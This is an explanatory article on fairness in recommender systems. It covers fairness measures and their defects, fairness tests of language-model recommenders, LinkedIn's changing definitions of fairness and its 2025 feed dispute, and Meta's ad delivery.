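Engineers can make a recommender fairer by changing the training data, the model's objective or the finished list of recommendations. They might add or reweight training examples so that a small group of users has more influence on what the model learns. Any model can then train on the corrected data. However, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fairness in Recommendation* that the loss of accuracy is hard to predict and that unfairness may persist on new data. They add that engineers need both the technical means and the legal right to alter the data.

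Changing the objective means training the model to minimise a sum such as

$$\text{prediction error} + \lambda \times \text{unfairness}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for fairness. Choosing it is a value judgement, as is choosing the weights in X's ranking formula.

Re-ranking reorders a model's output without changing the model, as LinkedIn does with its search results for job candidates. *Equity of Attention* re-ranks one search at a time. For each new ranking, it chooses the order that brings everyone's accumulated attention closest to their accumulated relevance, while keeping at least a chosen fraction of the original ranking quality, measured by DCG. A fraction of 100% allows only swaps between people of equal relevance, while 0% allows any order.

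Putting the three women first among the six applicants would raise their exposure by 82% but lower the DCG by only 1.1%, because the applicants are so similar. Doing so in 47% of searches would make the two groups' exposure match their relevance exactly, and would lower the DCG by about 0.5% on average. A good average NDCG is therefore no evidence of fairness to candidates. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) makes this point about hiring software, where a ranker can score well overall while systematically demoting one group.

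Improving fairness lowers ranking quality much more when the items differ more in relevance, as with the four songs. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Biega and colleagues improved fairness while keeping ranking quality high, though they say the trade-off offers "no free lunch". Their method guarantees a trade-off because it treats the original order as the best possible one and counts any departure from it as a loss.

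Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems*, argue that making recommendations fairer need not make them less useful to users. Popular items attract clicks partly because systems keep showing them, and a model that corrects for this may serve users better and spread exposure more widely. They add that most tests use a single fixed set of recommendations, so researchers know little about whether gains in fairness last once users start responding.

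Rampisela calculates the best achievable combinations of fairness and relevance for a given dataset, where neither can improve without harming the other, and then measures how far a recommender is from a chosen balance between the two. A recommender far from all of those combinations could become fairer without making its recommendations less relevant.

### When a language model makes the recommendations

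A user can tell a language model things that an older recommender could not read, such as "I am a 70-year-old woman". Researchers therefore test whether such statements change what the model recommends. They give the model the same viewing history with and without a stated gender or age, and compare the two lists of recommendations. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) used software to check that each pair of prompts was identical apart from the sentence about the user.

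One simple comparison is the *Jaccard similarity*, the number of items that two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of ten that share six items have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43. A researcher can calculate the similarity between the neutral list and each group's list, then measure how much it varies between groups. If mentioning that a user is old changes the list far more than mentioning that a user is young, the model is treating young users as the default.

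This variation can be misleading. In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?* (2026), Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro found near-zero variation between age groups in news recommendations, which looks very fair. But the variation was low because stating any age changed the list almost completely, so every group's similarity to the neutral list was close to zero.

A list can also change without getting worse, since people of different ages may want different things. In *CFaiRLLM* (2024), Deldjoo and Di Noia therefore take users' actual preferences into account when they compare the lists. Conversely, a model that ignores gender would pass the test even if the one list it gave everybody suited men better than women, so researchers still need to compare precision or NDCG between groups. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) reports such a gap separately from the change in the lists, which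 it describes as a measure of variation in behaviour, not of fairness "in an absolute sense".

Even when gender and age are left out, the model can often infer them from names or from the way someone writes. Providers can also be affected, because a model's general training can lead it to favour some items before it has any click data. GPT models, for instance, tended to recommend films made after 2000. Ma and colleagues found little research on whether language models are fair to providers of different genders or ethnicities, partly because datasets rarely record who the providers are.

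Language models add a fourth place to intervene, the prompt. Rotar and colleagues tested whether instructions about bias make a model's recommendations fairer. In the best case, for job recommendations from a Llama model, an instruction cut the variation between age groups by 74%, from 0.208 to 0.054. Accuracy did not clearly rise or fall across the prompts. Anyone can use this method, even with a model whose inner workings are secret, but Ma and colleagues consider it brittle because it depends on the model's reasoning ability and on the subject.

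A language model can also give two different lists in response to the same prompt, because it chooses its words partly at random. Many studies ran each prompt only once, according to Ma and colleagues. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* reduced this problem by using the same random choices for both prompts in a pair. Without that precaution or many repeated runs, the difference between a man's list and a woman's may be no larger than the difference between two lists for the same man.

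## Do different fairness scores agree about the same recommender?

Measures of the same kind of fairness usually rank recommenders similarly, but how fair each one appears can differ greatly between measures. Measures of different kinds of fairness can rank them in opposite orders. Most of the evidence comes from Rampisela, whose thesis brings together six studies of more than 29 measures. The tests mostly use stored records of what people watched, bought or listened to.

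Rampisela describes two measures that both run from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair). The same set of recommenders scored between 0 and 0.04 on one and between 0.6 and 1 on the other. A company and a critic could therefore honestly report opposite conclusions about the same recommenders by using different measures. Gaps like this can arise because a formula is defective, or because two formulas measure different things under the same name.

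### Defects in the formulas

Rampisela examined eight measures of how evenly a recommender shares exposure among items, regardless of relevance, and found defects in all of them. The most common is that a score cannot reach the ends of its stated range.

In the four-song example from the previous section, two users each receive two songs. The textbook maximum of the Gini index for four songs is 0.75, which would require one song to take all four places. But a list can't contain the same song twice, so the least fair arrangement gives both users the same two songs, and its Gini index is only 0.5. In general, the worst possible value is

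$$\text{Gini}_{\text{worst}} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

where $k$ is the length of each list and $n$ is the number of items. Someone who sees a score of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 will probably think the recommender is halfway to fair, when it could not be any less fair.

A recommender may also be unable to reach the fair end of the scale. If the service had ten songs, the two users could receive at most four different ones, so at least six would get no exposure. The Gini index would then lie between 0.6 and 0.8 whatever the recommender did. Even when there are enough places for every song, it may be impossible to divide them equally, as with four places and three songs.

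Rampisela's solution is to calculate the best and worst achievable scores and rescale:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{best}}{\text{worst} - \text{best}}$$

With ten songs, the correction changes a Gini index of 0.7 to 0.5, which is halfway between the fairest and least fair possible scores. It makes little difference for a large catalogue. In a dataset from the music service Last.fm with 2,823 items, the worst possible Gini index for lists of ten is already 0.996. It matters more for a company with few products, such as an insurer. The correction doesn't change how recommenders rank on a given dataset, so it helps people judge a single recommender but not choose between two. Some measures that give more weight to higher places in a list are harder to correct, because nobody has a general formula for the fairest arrangement.

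Entropy has a different problem, which is that its original formula is undefined if even one item is never recommended. The formula takes the logarithm of each item's share of the exposure, and the logarithm of 0 does not exist. It failed for all seven recommenders on all six datasets that Rampisela tested. Leaving items with no exposure out of the sum solves this. A similar failure occurs in a measure that compares how each item does with how it would do in a random ranking. The measure divides by the random-ranking result, which is 0 for an item that no user likes.

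*Qualification fairness* is the share of items in the catalogue that appear in at least one list, however often they appear. Suppose there are five songs and three users, and each user is recommended two songs. If three songs appear twice each, the score is 0.6. If one song appears three times, another twice and a third once, the score is still 0.6, but Jain's index falls from 0.6 to 0.51.

The *fraction of satisfied items* always gives a perfect fairness score when a service has more items than places. It divides the number of places by the number of items, rounds down, and counts an item as satisfied if it appears at least that many times. With four places and ten songs, 0.4 rounds down to 0, so every song counts as satisfied, including those that nobody receives. Rampisela could not fix this flaw without turning the score into a different measure.

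### Different scores, similar rankings

Rampisela tested the exposure measures on seven recommenders, using data on music, films, books and Amazon products. The recommenders ranged from one that shows everyone the most popular items to several neural networks. The table gives the scores of one neural network on the Last.fm data.

| Measure | Score | Perfect fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Jain's index | 0.13 | 1 |
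| Fraction of satisfied items | 0.23 | 1 |
| Qualification fairness | 0.68 | 1 |
| Entropy (corrected) | 0.76 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.78 | 0 |
| Squared gap from random exposure | 0.00002 | 0 |

The recommender looks unfair by Jain's index, reasonably fair by entropy and almost perfectly fair by the last measure. That score is tiny because each of the 2,823 items has only a small average exposure per user, and squaring a small gap makes it even smaller. The recommender was the fairest of the seven by every measure in the table.

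Rampisela compared whole rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures put the recommenders in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. On Last.fm, tau was between 0.71 and 1 for nearly all pairs of exposure measures. With seven recommenders, 0.71 means that two measures disagree about the order of 3 of the 21 pairs of recommenders. On a set of film ratings from MovieLens, tau was never below 0.81. Most of these measures are therefore redundant for choosing between recommenders, and their numbers conflict mainly because they use different scales.

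The scales respond differently to improvement, though. In an artificial test with 1,000 users and 10,000 items, Rampisela first gave everyone the same ten items, then gradually replaced them with items nobody had been shown. When the new items made up 90% of the recommendations, qualification fairness had reached 0.9, but Jain's index was still close to 0. Jain's formula squares the number of times each item is recommended, so one item that still went to all 1,000 users outweighed thousands that appeared once. A team tracking its progress with Jain's index might conclude that it had achieved almost nothing.

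### Is it fair to serve almost everyone badly?

Measures of fairness to users can differ in how they rank recommenders, not only in scale. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) compared seven recommenders on four datasets. On the video dataset, one recommender had an average NDCG of only 0.009, against 0.038 for the most accurate. It was the fairest of the seven by the standard deviation, which measures how far users' scores typically lie from the average, but the least fair by the Gini index.

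To see how this happens in a simplified case, suppose some users get perfect recommendations, which score 1, and the rest get useless ones, which score 0.

| Users with useless recommendations | Standard deviation | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The standard deviation depends on the absolute gaps between users, which are mostly zero when nearly everyone gets the same bad service. The Gini index measures gaps relative to the average, so it keeps rising as all the benefit goes to fewer users. Rampisela and colleagues ran a similar test, making the recommendations bad for another 10% of users at each step. They expected unfairness to peak when half the users had bad lists, so they counted the Gini index's continued rise as a fault. But it is also reasonable to think that a service that works for one person in ten is more unequal than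 one that works for half. The two measures reflect different ideas of inequality, and more data would not show which is right.

The same researchers designed *pairwise user unfairness*, the measure from the previous section that gives more weight to gaps between similar users. An older measure also considers similarity, but it compares the items in two users' lists and ignores whether the users like them. Its score hardly changed when the researchers replaced good lists with useless ones.

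Pairwise unfairness ranked recommenders much as the standard deviation did, with a tau of at least 0.62. It shares that measure's main weakness of giving a perfect score to a recommender that fails everybody equally. On three of the four datasets, less accurate recommenders strongly tended to get fairer scores. The scores are also small because most pairs of users have little in common. On the video data, none was above 0.0003, which could easily give a false impression of near-perfect fairness.

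### Combining fairness and relevance

One remedy is to combine fairness and relevance in a single score. Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?*, tested measures that do this for items. They used four recommenders on four datasets, with and without a re-ranking step that promoted rarely shown items within each user's top 25. Nearly all the exposure measures agreed on which version was fairest, and nearly all the relevance measures agreed on which was most relevant, but the two were almost never the same version. Some of the combined measures largely followed relevance, others tended to follow exposure, and one closely related pair followed neither consistently.

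The order of a formula's calculations helps to explain this. One measure that followed relevance, a version of Biega and colleagues' formula, compares attention with relevance separately for each user and then averages the results. That average improves when each user gets the items they like, which also improves precision and NDCG. Spreading exposure over more items does not in itself improve the score.

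One of the exposure measures instead adds up each item's exposure over all users before comparing it with a target. The sum doesn't show who received the item. Suppose the first user in the four-song example likes only A and B, and the second likes only C and D. If the recommender swaps their lists, neither user gets a song they like. But each song still appears once, which matches its target, so the measure would rate the result as perfectly fair if every place in a list counts equally.

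Many of the combined scores are also hard to interpret. On the Last.fm data, all eight versions of the recommenders scored 0.004 on a version of Biega and colleagues' formula, although their NDCG ranged from 0.10 to 0.26. Most users like only a few of the thousands of items, so nearly every term in the formula's sum is close to zero. On a set of film ratings, one recommender scored 0.93, 0.23 and less than 0.001 on three combined measures for which 0 is the fairest score.

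Rampisela and colleagues also built an artificial case in which the recommendations improved. At the start, every user got the same ten items, which only one user liked. By the end, each user got ten different and relevant items. Five of the combined measures stayed below 0.0015 throughout, so even the starting point scored as almost perfectly fair.

### Distance to the Pareto frontier

Rampisela tries to repair this with the method from the previous section, which scores a recommender by its distance from a chosen balance of fairness and relevance. The best combinations that the data allow form the *Pareto frontier*. If both users in the four-song example like only A and B, the frontier has three points:

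| First user's list | Second user's list | Average precision | Gini index for songs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A, B | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, B | A, C | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| A, C | B, D | 0.5 | 0 |

A recommender that recommends songs A and C to both users has a precision of 0.5 and a Gini index of 0.5. It is not on the frontier, because recommending B and D to the second user instead would make it perfectly fair to the songs without lowering its precision.

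For a real dataset, Rampisela's algorithm starts with the most relevant lists possible, based on the hidden part of users' records. It then makes them fairer step by step until they are as fair as possible. The designer can choose any target on the frontier between fairness and relevance, such as the midpoint if both matter equally.

In tests on six datasets, 12 pairs of relevance and exposure measures worked with this method. None of the existing measures, separate or combined, reliably ranked recommenders in the same order as the distance did. The method therefore adds information, but no independent standard shows that its order is right. The target is still a value judgement, like the weight $\lambda$ in a training objective. The target is also very hard to reach, because the algorithm builds the frontier from records that a real recommender cannot access.

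### Group averages can hide gaps between individuals

In the previous section's example, two groups had similar averages despite large gaps between individuals, but the researchers had handpicked the groups. The full results in *Stairway to Fairness* (Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) show how general the pattern is.

The researchers tested four small language models as recommenders: Llama, Qwen, GLM and Ministral. Each model received a user's history once with three personal attributes and once without, which made eight recommenders. For film recommendations, the attributes were gender, age and whether the person worked; for jobs, degree, subject and experience; and for music, gender, age and continent. The researchers formed a group for every combination of attributes that occurred, such as working women aged 25 to 49. The table shows GLM's results without the attributes in the prompt.

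| Dataset | Users | Groups | Average NDCG | Gini index between groups | Gini index between individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 620 | 12 | 0.231 | 0.130 | 0.705 |
| Jobs | 523 | 36 | 0.041 | 0.828 | 0.956 |
| Music | 16,611 | 29 | 0.462 | 0.162 | 0.462 |

For films and music, the gaps between groups were small. Inequality within groups was almost as high as inequality between all individuals, however the researchers divided the users. Inequality between groups generally grew as they used more attributes to divide users into smaller groups. A recommender that looks fair to women and men, and to young and old, may therefore still be unfair to older women.

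The results for jobs are less informative. GLM found a suitable job title for only about 5% of users, partly because many titles in the data were very specific, such as "Chicago Concierge Manager". Half the groups had seven members or fewer, so a single success could change a group's average a lot.

Chance probably inflates the gaps between individuals too. Suppose two people like the same recommended song equally, but only one happened to play it during the period covered by the hidden records. The test counts the song as a success for that person and a failure for the other. Averaging over a large group removes much of this noise, but individual scores still contain it, so the true gaps between individuals may be smaller than those in the table. Measuring how much smaller would require direct evidence of satisfaction, such as a survey.

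Rampisela and colleagues also checked whether a measure of fairness to individuals could replace one for groups. They required a tau of at least 0.9, which allows only one pair of the eight recommenders to change places. No measure for individuals met this standard consistently. However, the Gini index ranked the same recommender first for groups and individuals on all three datasets, so it may be a rough guide for a company that has no data on its users' gender or age.

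The fairness ranking again depended on the formula. For films, Llama without the personal attributes had the lowest NDCG of the eight recommenders. It was the fairest to individuals by standard deviation but the least fair by the Gini index.

### What a practitioner should report

Rampisela recommends using the original exposure formulas only to compare recommenders, and corrected ones to judge how fair a single recommender is. She also advises measuring fairness and relevance separately, and checking fairness to individuals as well as to groups. Many of the measures are redundant, so one well-chosen measure for each question is usually enough, and a long list of scores could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

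A useful report would state who each score is about, how long the lists are, and the best and worst possible scores. It would show average quality next to any measure of inequality between users, so that readers don't mistake equally bad service for success. For group comparisons, it would include the size of each group and the spread within it.

For example, two of the recommenders in the Last.fm tests had the following results:

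| | BPR | MultiVAE |
|---|---|---|
| Average NDCG | 0.223 | 0.219 |
| Gini index for items (possible range 0.04 to 0.996) | 0.885 | 0.781 |
| Share of items that appear in at least one list | 43% | 68% |

Choosing MultiVAE would lower the average NDCG by about 2% and show users far more of the catalogue. These figures do not measure fairness between users, which would need separate rows.

Even careful tests on stored data are limited by the items that users never came across, and their results can differ from those of trials on live users. Rampisela cites interviews and surveys in which people associated fairness more with privacy, inclusion and transparency than with the quantities in these formulas. A company should therefore ask the people affected what they consider fair before it chooses a measure, and follow up with a live trial.

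## How does LinkedIn define fairness, and why do its users' tests disagree?

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, has run a live trial of this kind, and its researchers have published how they define fairness. Their definition changed between 2019 and 2023. At first, the company reordered recruiters' search results so that women and men appeared in proportion to their numbers. It later decided that its models should score everyone equally accurately and that it would pursue fair outcomes through product design. In late 2025, many women tested LinkedIn's feed and concluded that it favoured men, but the company denied this.

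### Re-ranking recruiters' search results

LinkedIn Recruiter lets employers search for candidates by skills, job title, location and so on. A model then ranks the people who match by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, wanted the top of each list to have the same share of women and men as the full set of matching candidates. They measured departures from this target with *skew*:

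$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\left(\frac{\text{group } g\text{'s share of the top } k}{\text{group } g\text{'s share of all matching candidates}}\right)$$

A skew of 0 means the group has exactly its target share, and a negative skew means it has less. If men are 40% of the matching candidates but only 20 of the top 100, their skew is ln(0.5), or −0.69. (Geyik and colleagues print −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm.) *MinSkew* is the skew of the worst-represented group.

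The re-ranking algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top. At each position $k$, it multiplies each group's target share by $k$, then rounds down for the group's minimum and up for its maximum. If a group is below its minimum, the algorithm takes that group's best remaining candidate. Otherwise it takes the best remaining candidate among all groups that have not reached their maximums.

Suppose that 60% of the matching candidates are men and 40% are women, and that the five highest scores all belong to men.

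| Position | Minimum men so far | Minimum women so far | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Man |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | Man |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Woman |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | Man |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | Woman |

The top five would have been all men, but now includes two women. The order within each gender stays the same.

LinkedIn tested this re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users. A random half saw the re-ranked results and the rest saw the original order.

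| | Original order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with representative results | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew in the top 100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |

A search counted as representative if both genders met their minimum at every position. The MinSkew figures mean that the worse-represented gender had roughly 77% of its target share before the change and 99% after it. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then introduced the re-ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide.

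The trial is good evidence that LinkedIn could make its lists representative without losing business. It is weaker evidence that women benefited, because the message counts combine all candidates, so they do not show whether recruiters contacted more women.

The target also depends on who matches the search. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches as qualified, so they describe their method as a form of equal opportunity. But if a recruiter searches for a job title that men use more often than equally experienced women, the re-ranked list will reproduce that imbalance.

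### Equal standards at the margin

A list can be representative even if the scores used to rank it underrate one group. Yu and Saint-Jacques (2022), in *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace*, therefore looked for a way to test the scores that LinkedIn's models produce. They began with the principle that equally qualified people should get equal opportunities, but nobody outside the selection process can fully observe how qualified people are.

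They adapted a test that the economist Gary Becker developed in the 1950s to detect discrimination by employers. If an employer demands more of women than of men, the women who barely qualified to be hired should do better in the job than the men who barely qualified.

Comparing everyone who was hired would be misleading. In one of Yu and Saint-Jacques's examples, an employer hires anybody whose chance of doing well is at least 0.6:

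| | Hired with a chance of 0.6 | Hired with 0.8 | Hired with 1.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group O | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Group X | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0.78 |

The employer applied the same standard to both groups, but the averages differ because group X has more members who are highly qualified. The least qualified people hired from each group have a chance of 0.6, which correctly shows that the standard was equal.

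LinkedIn acts much like this employer when it sends InstaJob alerts. A model scores how likely a member is to apply for a new job and then get a recruiter's attention, and LinkedIn sends an alert if the score is above a threshold. Yu and Saint-Jacques compared women and men who scored just above it. A ranked list has no single threshold, since any change in score can move someone up or down, so for rankings they required women and men to have the same average results at every score. LinkedIn calls this predictive parity.

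An old version of InstaJob underrated men, who went on to get better results than women with similar scores. Yu and Saint-Jacques estimated that if LinkedIn corrected the scores and sent the same number of alerts, the total result the model was designed to maximise would rise by almost 1%, but more alerts would go to men and fewer to women. Someone who judged fairness by women's share of the alerts would think the correction made the system less fair.

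An old version of People You May Know, which suggests new connections, had the opposite fault and underrated women. (Yu and Saint-Jacques write that men moved up in the corrected ranking, which contradicts their own finding and is probably a slip.)

Yu and Saint-Jacques chose not to test for bias among LinkedIn's users, which they call human bias. If recruiters tend to ignore good applications from women, an accurate model will send women fewer alerts and still pass the test. Yu and Saint-Jacques propose to tackle human bias by changing the product. For example, LinkedIn could tell hesitant applicants that they are in the top 10%, or display applicants' experience more prominently than their names and photos.

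The distinction helps engineers because adjusting a score will not make a recruiter less prejudiced. But a woman who misses a job alert loses just as much whatever the source of the bias. LinkedIn also chose to include recruiters' attention in what the model predicts. Yu and Saint-Jacques accept each model's objective as given and leave the question of whether it is fair to future research.

### Equal treatment and equitable outcomes

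In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero Candela, Wu and colleagues (2023) turned these ideas into a company-wide framework. The framework separates *equal treatment*, which LinkedIn expects of its models and checks with predictive parity, from *product equity*, which means pursuing equitable outcomes through product design.

Their example is a list of 100 people, 80 men and 20 women. Suppose a recruiter reads only the first ten names. A rule of equal numbers would put five women among them, and the 2019 algorithm would put two. Equal treatment doesn't require any particular number, so all ten can be men if they have the highest scores and the scores are equally accurate for both genders.

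Quiñonero Candela and colleagues give practical reasons for the separation. Definitions of fairness conflict, as the COMPAS dispute showed, and what is fair depends on the product. Engineers also need to know which expectations their models must meet. The framework lets a team check its model against one standard without first deciding how many women should be in the top ten.

Accurate predictions can still carry existing inequality forward. Quiñonero Candela and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment may preserve the status quo, and they present this as a conscious choice. Saint-Jacques had similarly told Fortune (2020) that treating people the same way does not guarantee equal outcomes. At that time, LinkedIn was checking whether even apparently neutral changes, such as a new background colour, affected groups differently.

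The 2023 framework classifies the type of re-ranking used in 2019 as an equity measure, so LinkedIn no longer treats proportional representation as part of model fairness, though the company may still pursue it.

Equal treatment can require taking gender into account. In People Also Viewed, a feature that suggests related profiles, LinkedIn found that the model's scores for women were too low and used gender to correct them. A model that receives people's gender can pass the test of predictive parity when one that doesn't receive it fails.

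### An outside check of recruiter search

Outsiders can test LinkedIn's 2019 definition of fairness much more easily than the current one, because they can count the women in a list but can't see LinkedIn's scores or which candidates later answered a recruiter. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested the 2019 definition without LinkedIn's help. They ran 78 searches on a cheaper version of Recruiter and collected data on about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender from first names, and these inferences matched their manual labels 95% of the time.

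In nearly every search based on a real job advert, women were under-represented among the first 25 candidates. The gap almost disappeared by about rank 75 to 100. For the 12 searches with nearly complete lists, the average MinSkew in each of the top 25, 50, 75 and 100 was significantly worse than the −0.011 that LinkedIn had reported. When the researchers repeated searches on later days, women were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of the top 25 or top 50.

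The shortage of women in the top 25 is the most convincing of these results, because chance would have favoured women about as often as men. MinSkew is less informative about bias against women, because it is negative whenever either gender falls short of its target. Its values do suggest that the lists were less balanced than those in LinkedIn's trial, but Behzad and colleagues could not tell whether the company still used the same algorithm.

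The researchers interpret the shrinking gap as a sign that LinkedIn probably still adjusts its rankings for gender. This is weak evidence, because the gap must eventually shrink in any ranking. By the end of the list, the share of women equals their share of all the candidates. Six of the eight lists collected specifically for completeness had fewer than 200 people, so the first 100 made up more than half of each.

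LinkedIn's search therefore looks unfair to women by the 2019 definition, at least near the top of the results. It is unknown whether it also fails the 2023 definition. Women could be scarce in the top 25 because the model underestimates how often recruiters will choose them, or because it accurately predicts that recruiters will choose them less often than men.

### Women who posted as men

The dispute of late 2025 was about a different product, the feed, where LinkedIn shows members each other's posts. Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* traces the dispute to Cindy Gallop, an entrepreneur with more than 140,000 followers. Her reach had fallen sharply, so she asked friends to publish the same post as she did. Hers reached about 800 people, while two men with far fewer followers each got several thousand impressions (times LinkedIn displayed the post).

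Other women then changed their own profiles. Megan Cornish, a mental health professional, presented herself as a man and asked ChatGPT to make her language more "male coded". ChatGPT replaced words like "communicator" with phrases about "driving ethical growth". Hinchliffe (2025) reported further cases in *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?*, as did Sifted and TechCrunch's *OK, what's going on with LinkedIn's algo?*.

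| Person | What changed | Reported effect on reach |
|---|---|---|
| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | Up 220% |
| Marilynn Joyner | Gender setting | Up 238% within a day |
| Kamales Lardi | Gender setting | Up 421% in a few days |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Up 818% on the previous seven days |
| Megan Cornish | Gender and wording | Quadrupled within a week |
| Cass Cooper | Profile altered to look like a white man's, then a Black man's | Fell sharply, then did even worse |

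Cooper, a Black writer and inclusion strategist, had suspected that white women's results would not apply to everyone. Telford also looked through hundreds of posts and comments about the experiments and found that some women and men had seen no meaningful change.

LinkedIn replied that its algorithms "do not use gender as a ranking signal", according to NDTV's *Women Swap Pronouns For He/Him, Add Fake Mustaches, Accuse LinkedIn Of Sexism*. Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, added that its engineers had examined some of the posts and found that gender and pronouns did not influence their distribution. Social Media Today's *Does LinkedIn’s algorithm promote male profiles over female?* quotes Jain as saying that LinkedIn runs internal tests to make sure the feed does not systematically rank any group lower. Jain did not give the numbers behind these conclusions, so outsiders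 can't check them.

### Three different measurements

LinkedIn and its users were answering different questions:

| Question | Who addressed it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feed's model receive the author's gender? | LinkedIn, in its reply | No |
| Are its scores equally accurate for women and men? | LinkedIn, whose 2023 framework applies this standard to people who post | No published figures |
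| Did reach change after someone changed a profile? | Users | Often yes, sometimes no, sometimes it fell |

A user's reach can change greatly even when the answer to either of LinkedIn's questions is reassuring. Suppose readers respond to 4% of the posts they see from Luke and 2% of identical posts from Lucy (these numbers are invented). A model with no information about gender can still learn from each author's record that Luke's posts get more responses. It correctly predicts 4% for Luke and 2% for Lucy, so it has predictive parity, but it ranks Luke's posts higher. If Lucy changes her name to Luke, readers respond more, and the model's predictions for her posts gradually rise.

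A model trained on responses could also learn to favour the language of finance or technology, where most authors are men. Carol Kulik, who studies workplaces at the University of South Australia, told Telford that she didn't doubt LinkedIn's denial but was sure the algorithm would be sensitive to gendered language. Cornish's result could therefore come from her new vocabulary, her new gender or both.

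Neither route explains Taylor's result well, because she changed only a setting, which other members presumably could not see. Her result therefore conflicts most directly with LinkedIn's statement. Either the setting somehow affected her reach or something else happened at the same time.

A large rise could easily be due to chance, because reach varies greatly from post to post. If a member's posts usually get 500 impressions but one in ten gets 5,000, then after an ordinary week she has a one in ten chance of seeing a 900% rise on her next post, whatever her profile says. If a thousand women like her tried the experiment, about a hundred would see such a rise by luck, and they would have the most striking results to report.

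Several of the women also began their tests after their visibility had dropped, when some recovery was likely anyway. Nicole Ratcliffe told The Independent that hers had fallen over about a year before she spent 48 hours as "Nick". Posts about the experiment could also attract attention in their own right, as Cornish's did when it went viral.

The same objections apply to Cooper's fall in reach, so it does not establish racial bias. The objections also do not show that the feed is fair. Gallop's comparison avoids the problem of timing, since several people published the same text, but those people had different followers and different histories on the site.

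### What a randomised test would need

A convincing test would assign gender at random and keep everything else as constant as possible. Volunteers could write their posts in advance, avoid mentioning the experiment, and spend one week with their gender set to "male" and another with it set to "female", tossing a coin to decide the order. The organisers would publish every result, including those that showed no difference. They would vary the gender setting, the visible name and photo, and the wording separately to find out which change matters. They would also need enough volunteers of different races to see whether the effect differs by race.

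The number of volunteers a trial needs depends on how much reach varies. Suppose a member's weekly reach typically varies by a factor of two in either direction. By a standard calculation, fewer than 20 volunteers would probably be enough to detect a doubling of reach, but detecting a 10% rise would take about 850. So if changing the setting usually had effects as large as those in the table, even a small, careful trial should detect them.

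A controlled test of job recommendations shows that real effects can be much smaller. Zhang and Kuhn (2025), in *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, created identical male and female profiles on China's four largest job boards. The jobs recommended to women paid 0.2% less and required 0.9% less experience. Casual before-and-after comparisons could not have detected differences this small, though these figures do not predict the size of any bias in LinkedIn's feed.

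Outsiders would struggle to copy this design on LinkedIn. Behzad and colleagues tried to create artificial profiles, but were hindered by the site's spam detection and identity checks. They also had ethical concerns about going further, and want LinkedIn to give researchers test accounts that real recruiters never see. In a petition, *Calling for Fair Visibility for All on LinkedIn*, users ask for an independent audit of the feed, but nobody appears to have published a controlled one.

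LinkedIn could answer part of the question without any volunteers. Its engineers could take a large sample of real posts, change only the author's gender, name or wording, and compare the model's scores. This would show whether the change directly affects the scores. Measuring how readers react, and how the model then learns from those reactions, would still require a live trial.

Any new audit would examine a different feed from the one the women tested. In March 2026, LinkedIn described how it had rebuilt its recommendations with large language models (PPC Land, 2026). According to ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Feed Uses LLMs to Serve 1.3 Billion Users*, the new system processes text that includes the post and information about its author. If that information includes a first name, the model could infer the author's gender.

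## Did a legal target make Meta's delivery of adverts fairer?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had to agree on a definition of fairness with the US government when it settled a lawsuit over housing adverts in 2022, whereas LinkedIn chose its own definitions. Meta then built a system to meet the agreed target, and published checks from 2024 show that it did. Outside researchers confirmed that the system makes delivery more balanced, but also found that adverts reached about 10% fewer people for the same money.

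### How neutral targeting becomes skewed delivery

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is allowed to see an advert, such as adults living near a block of flats, and sets a budget. The budget usually doesn't stretch to everyone, so Meta's software picks the people who actually see the advert. Whenever a user is about to reach a space for an advert, the software runs an auction between the adverts aimed at that user. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

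$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Meta generally also sets the bids on the advertiser's behalf.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a landlord bids $2 per click for an advert whose quality score is worth 1 cent. The model predicts a 3% chance of a click from a typical man and 2% from a typical woman, so the advert is worth 7 cents in the man's auction and 5 cents in the woman's. If the strongest rival is worth 6 cents in both, only the man sees the landlord's advert. The one-point difference in predicted clicks causes this even though the landlord never mentioned gender, and it can do so even if the predictions are accurate.

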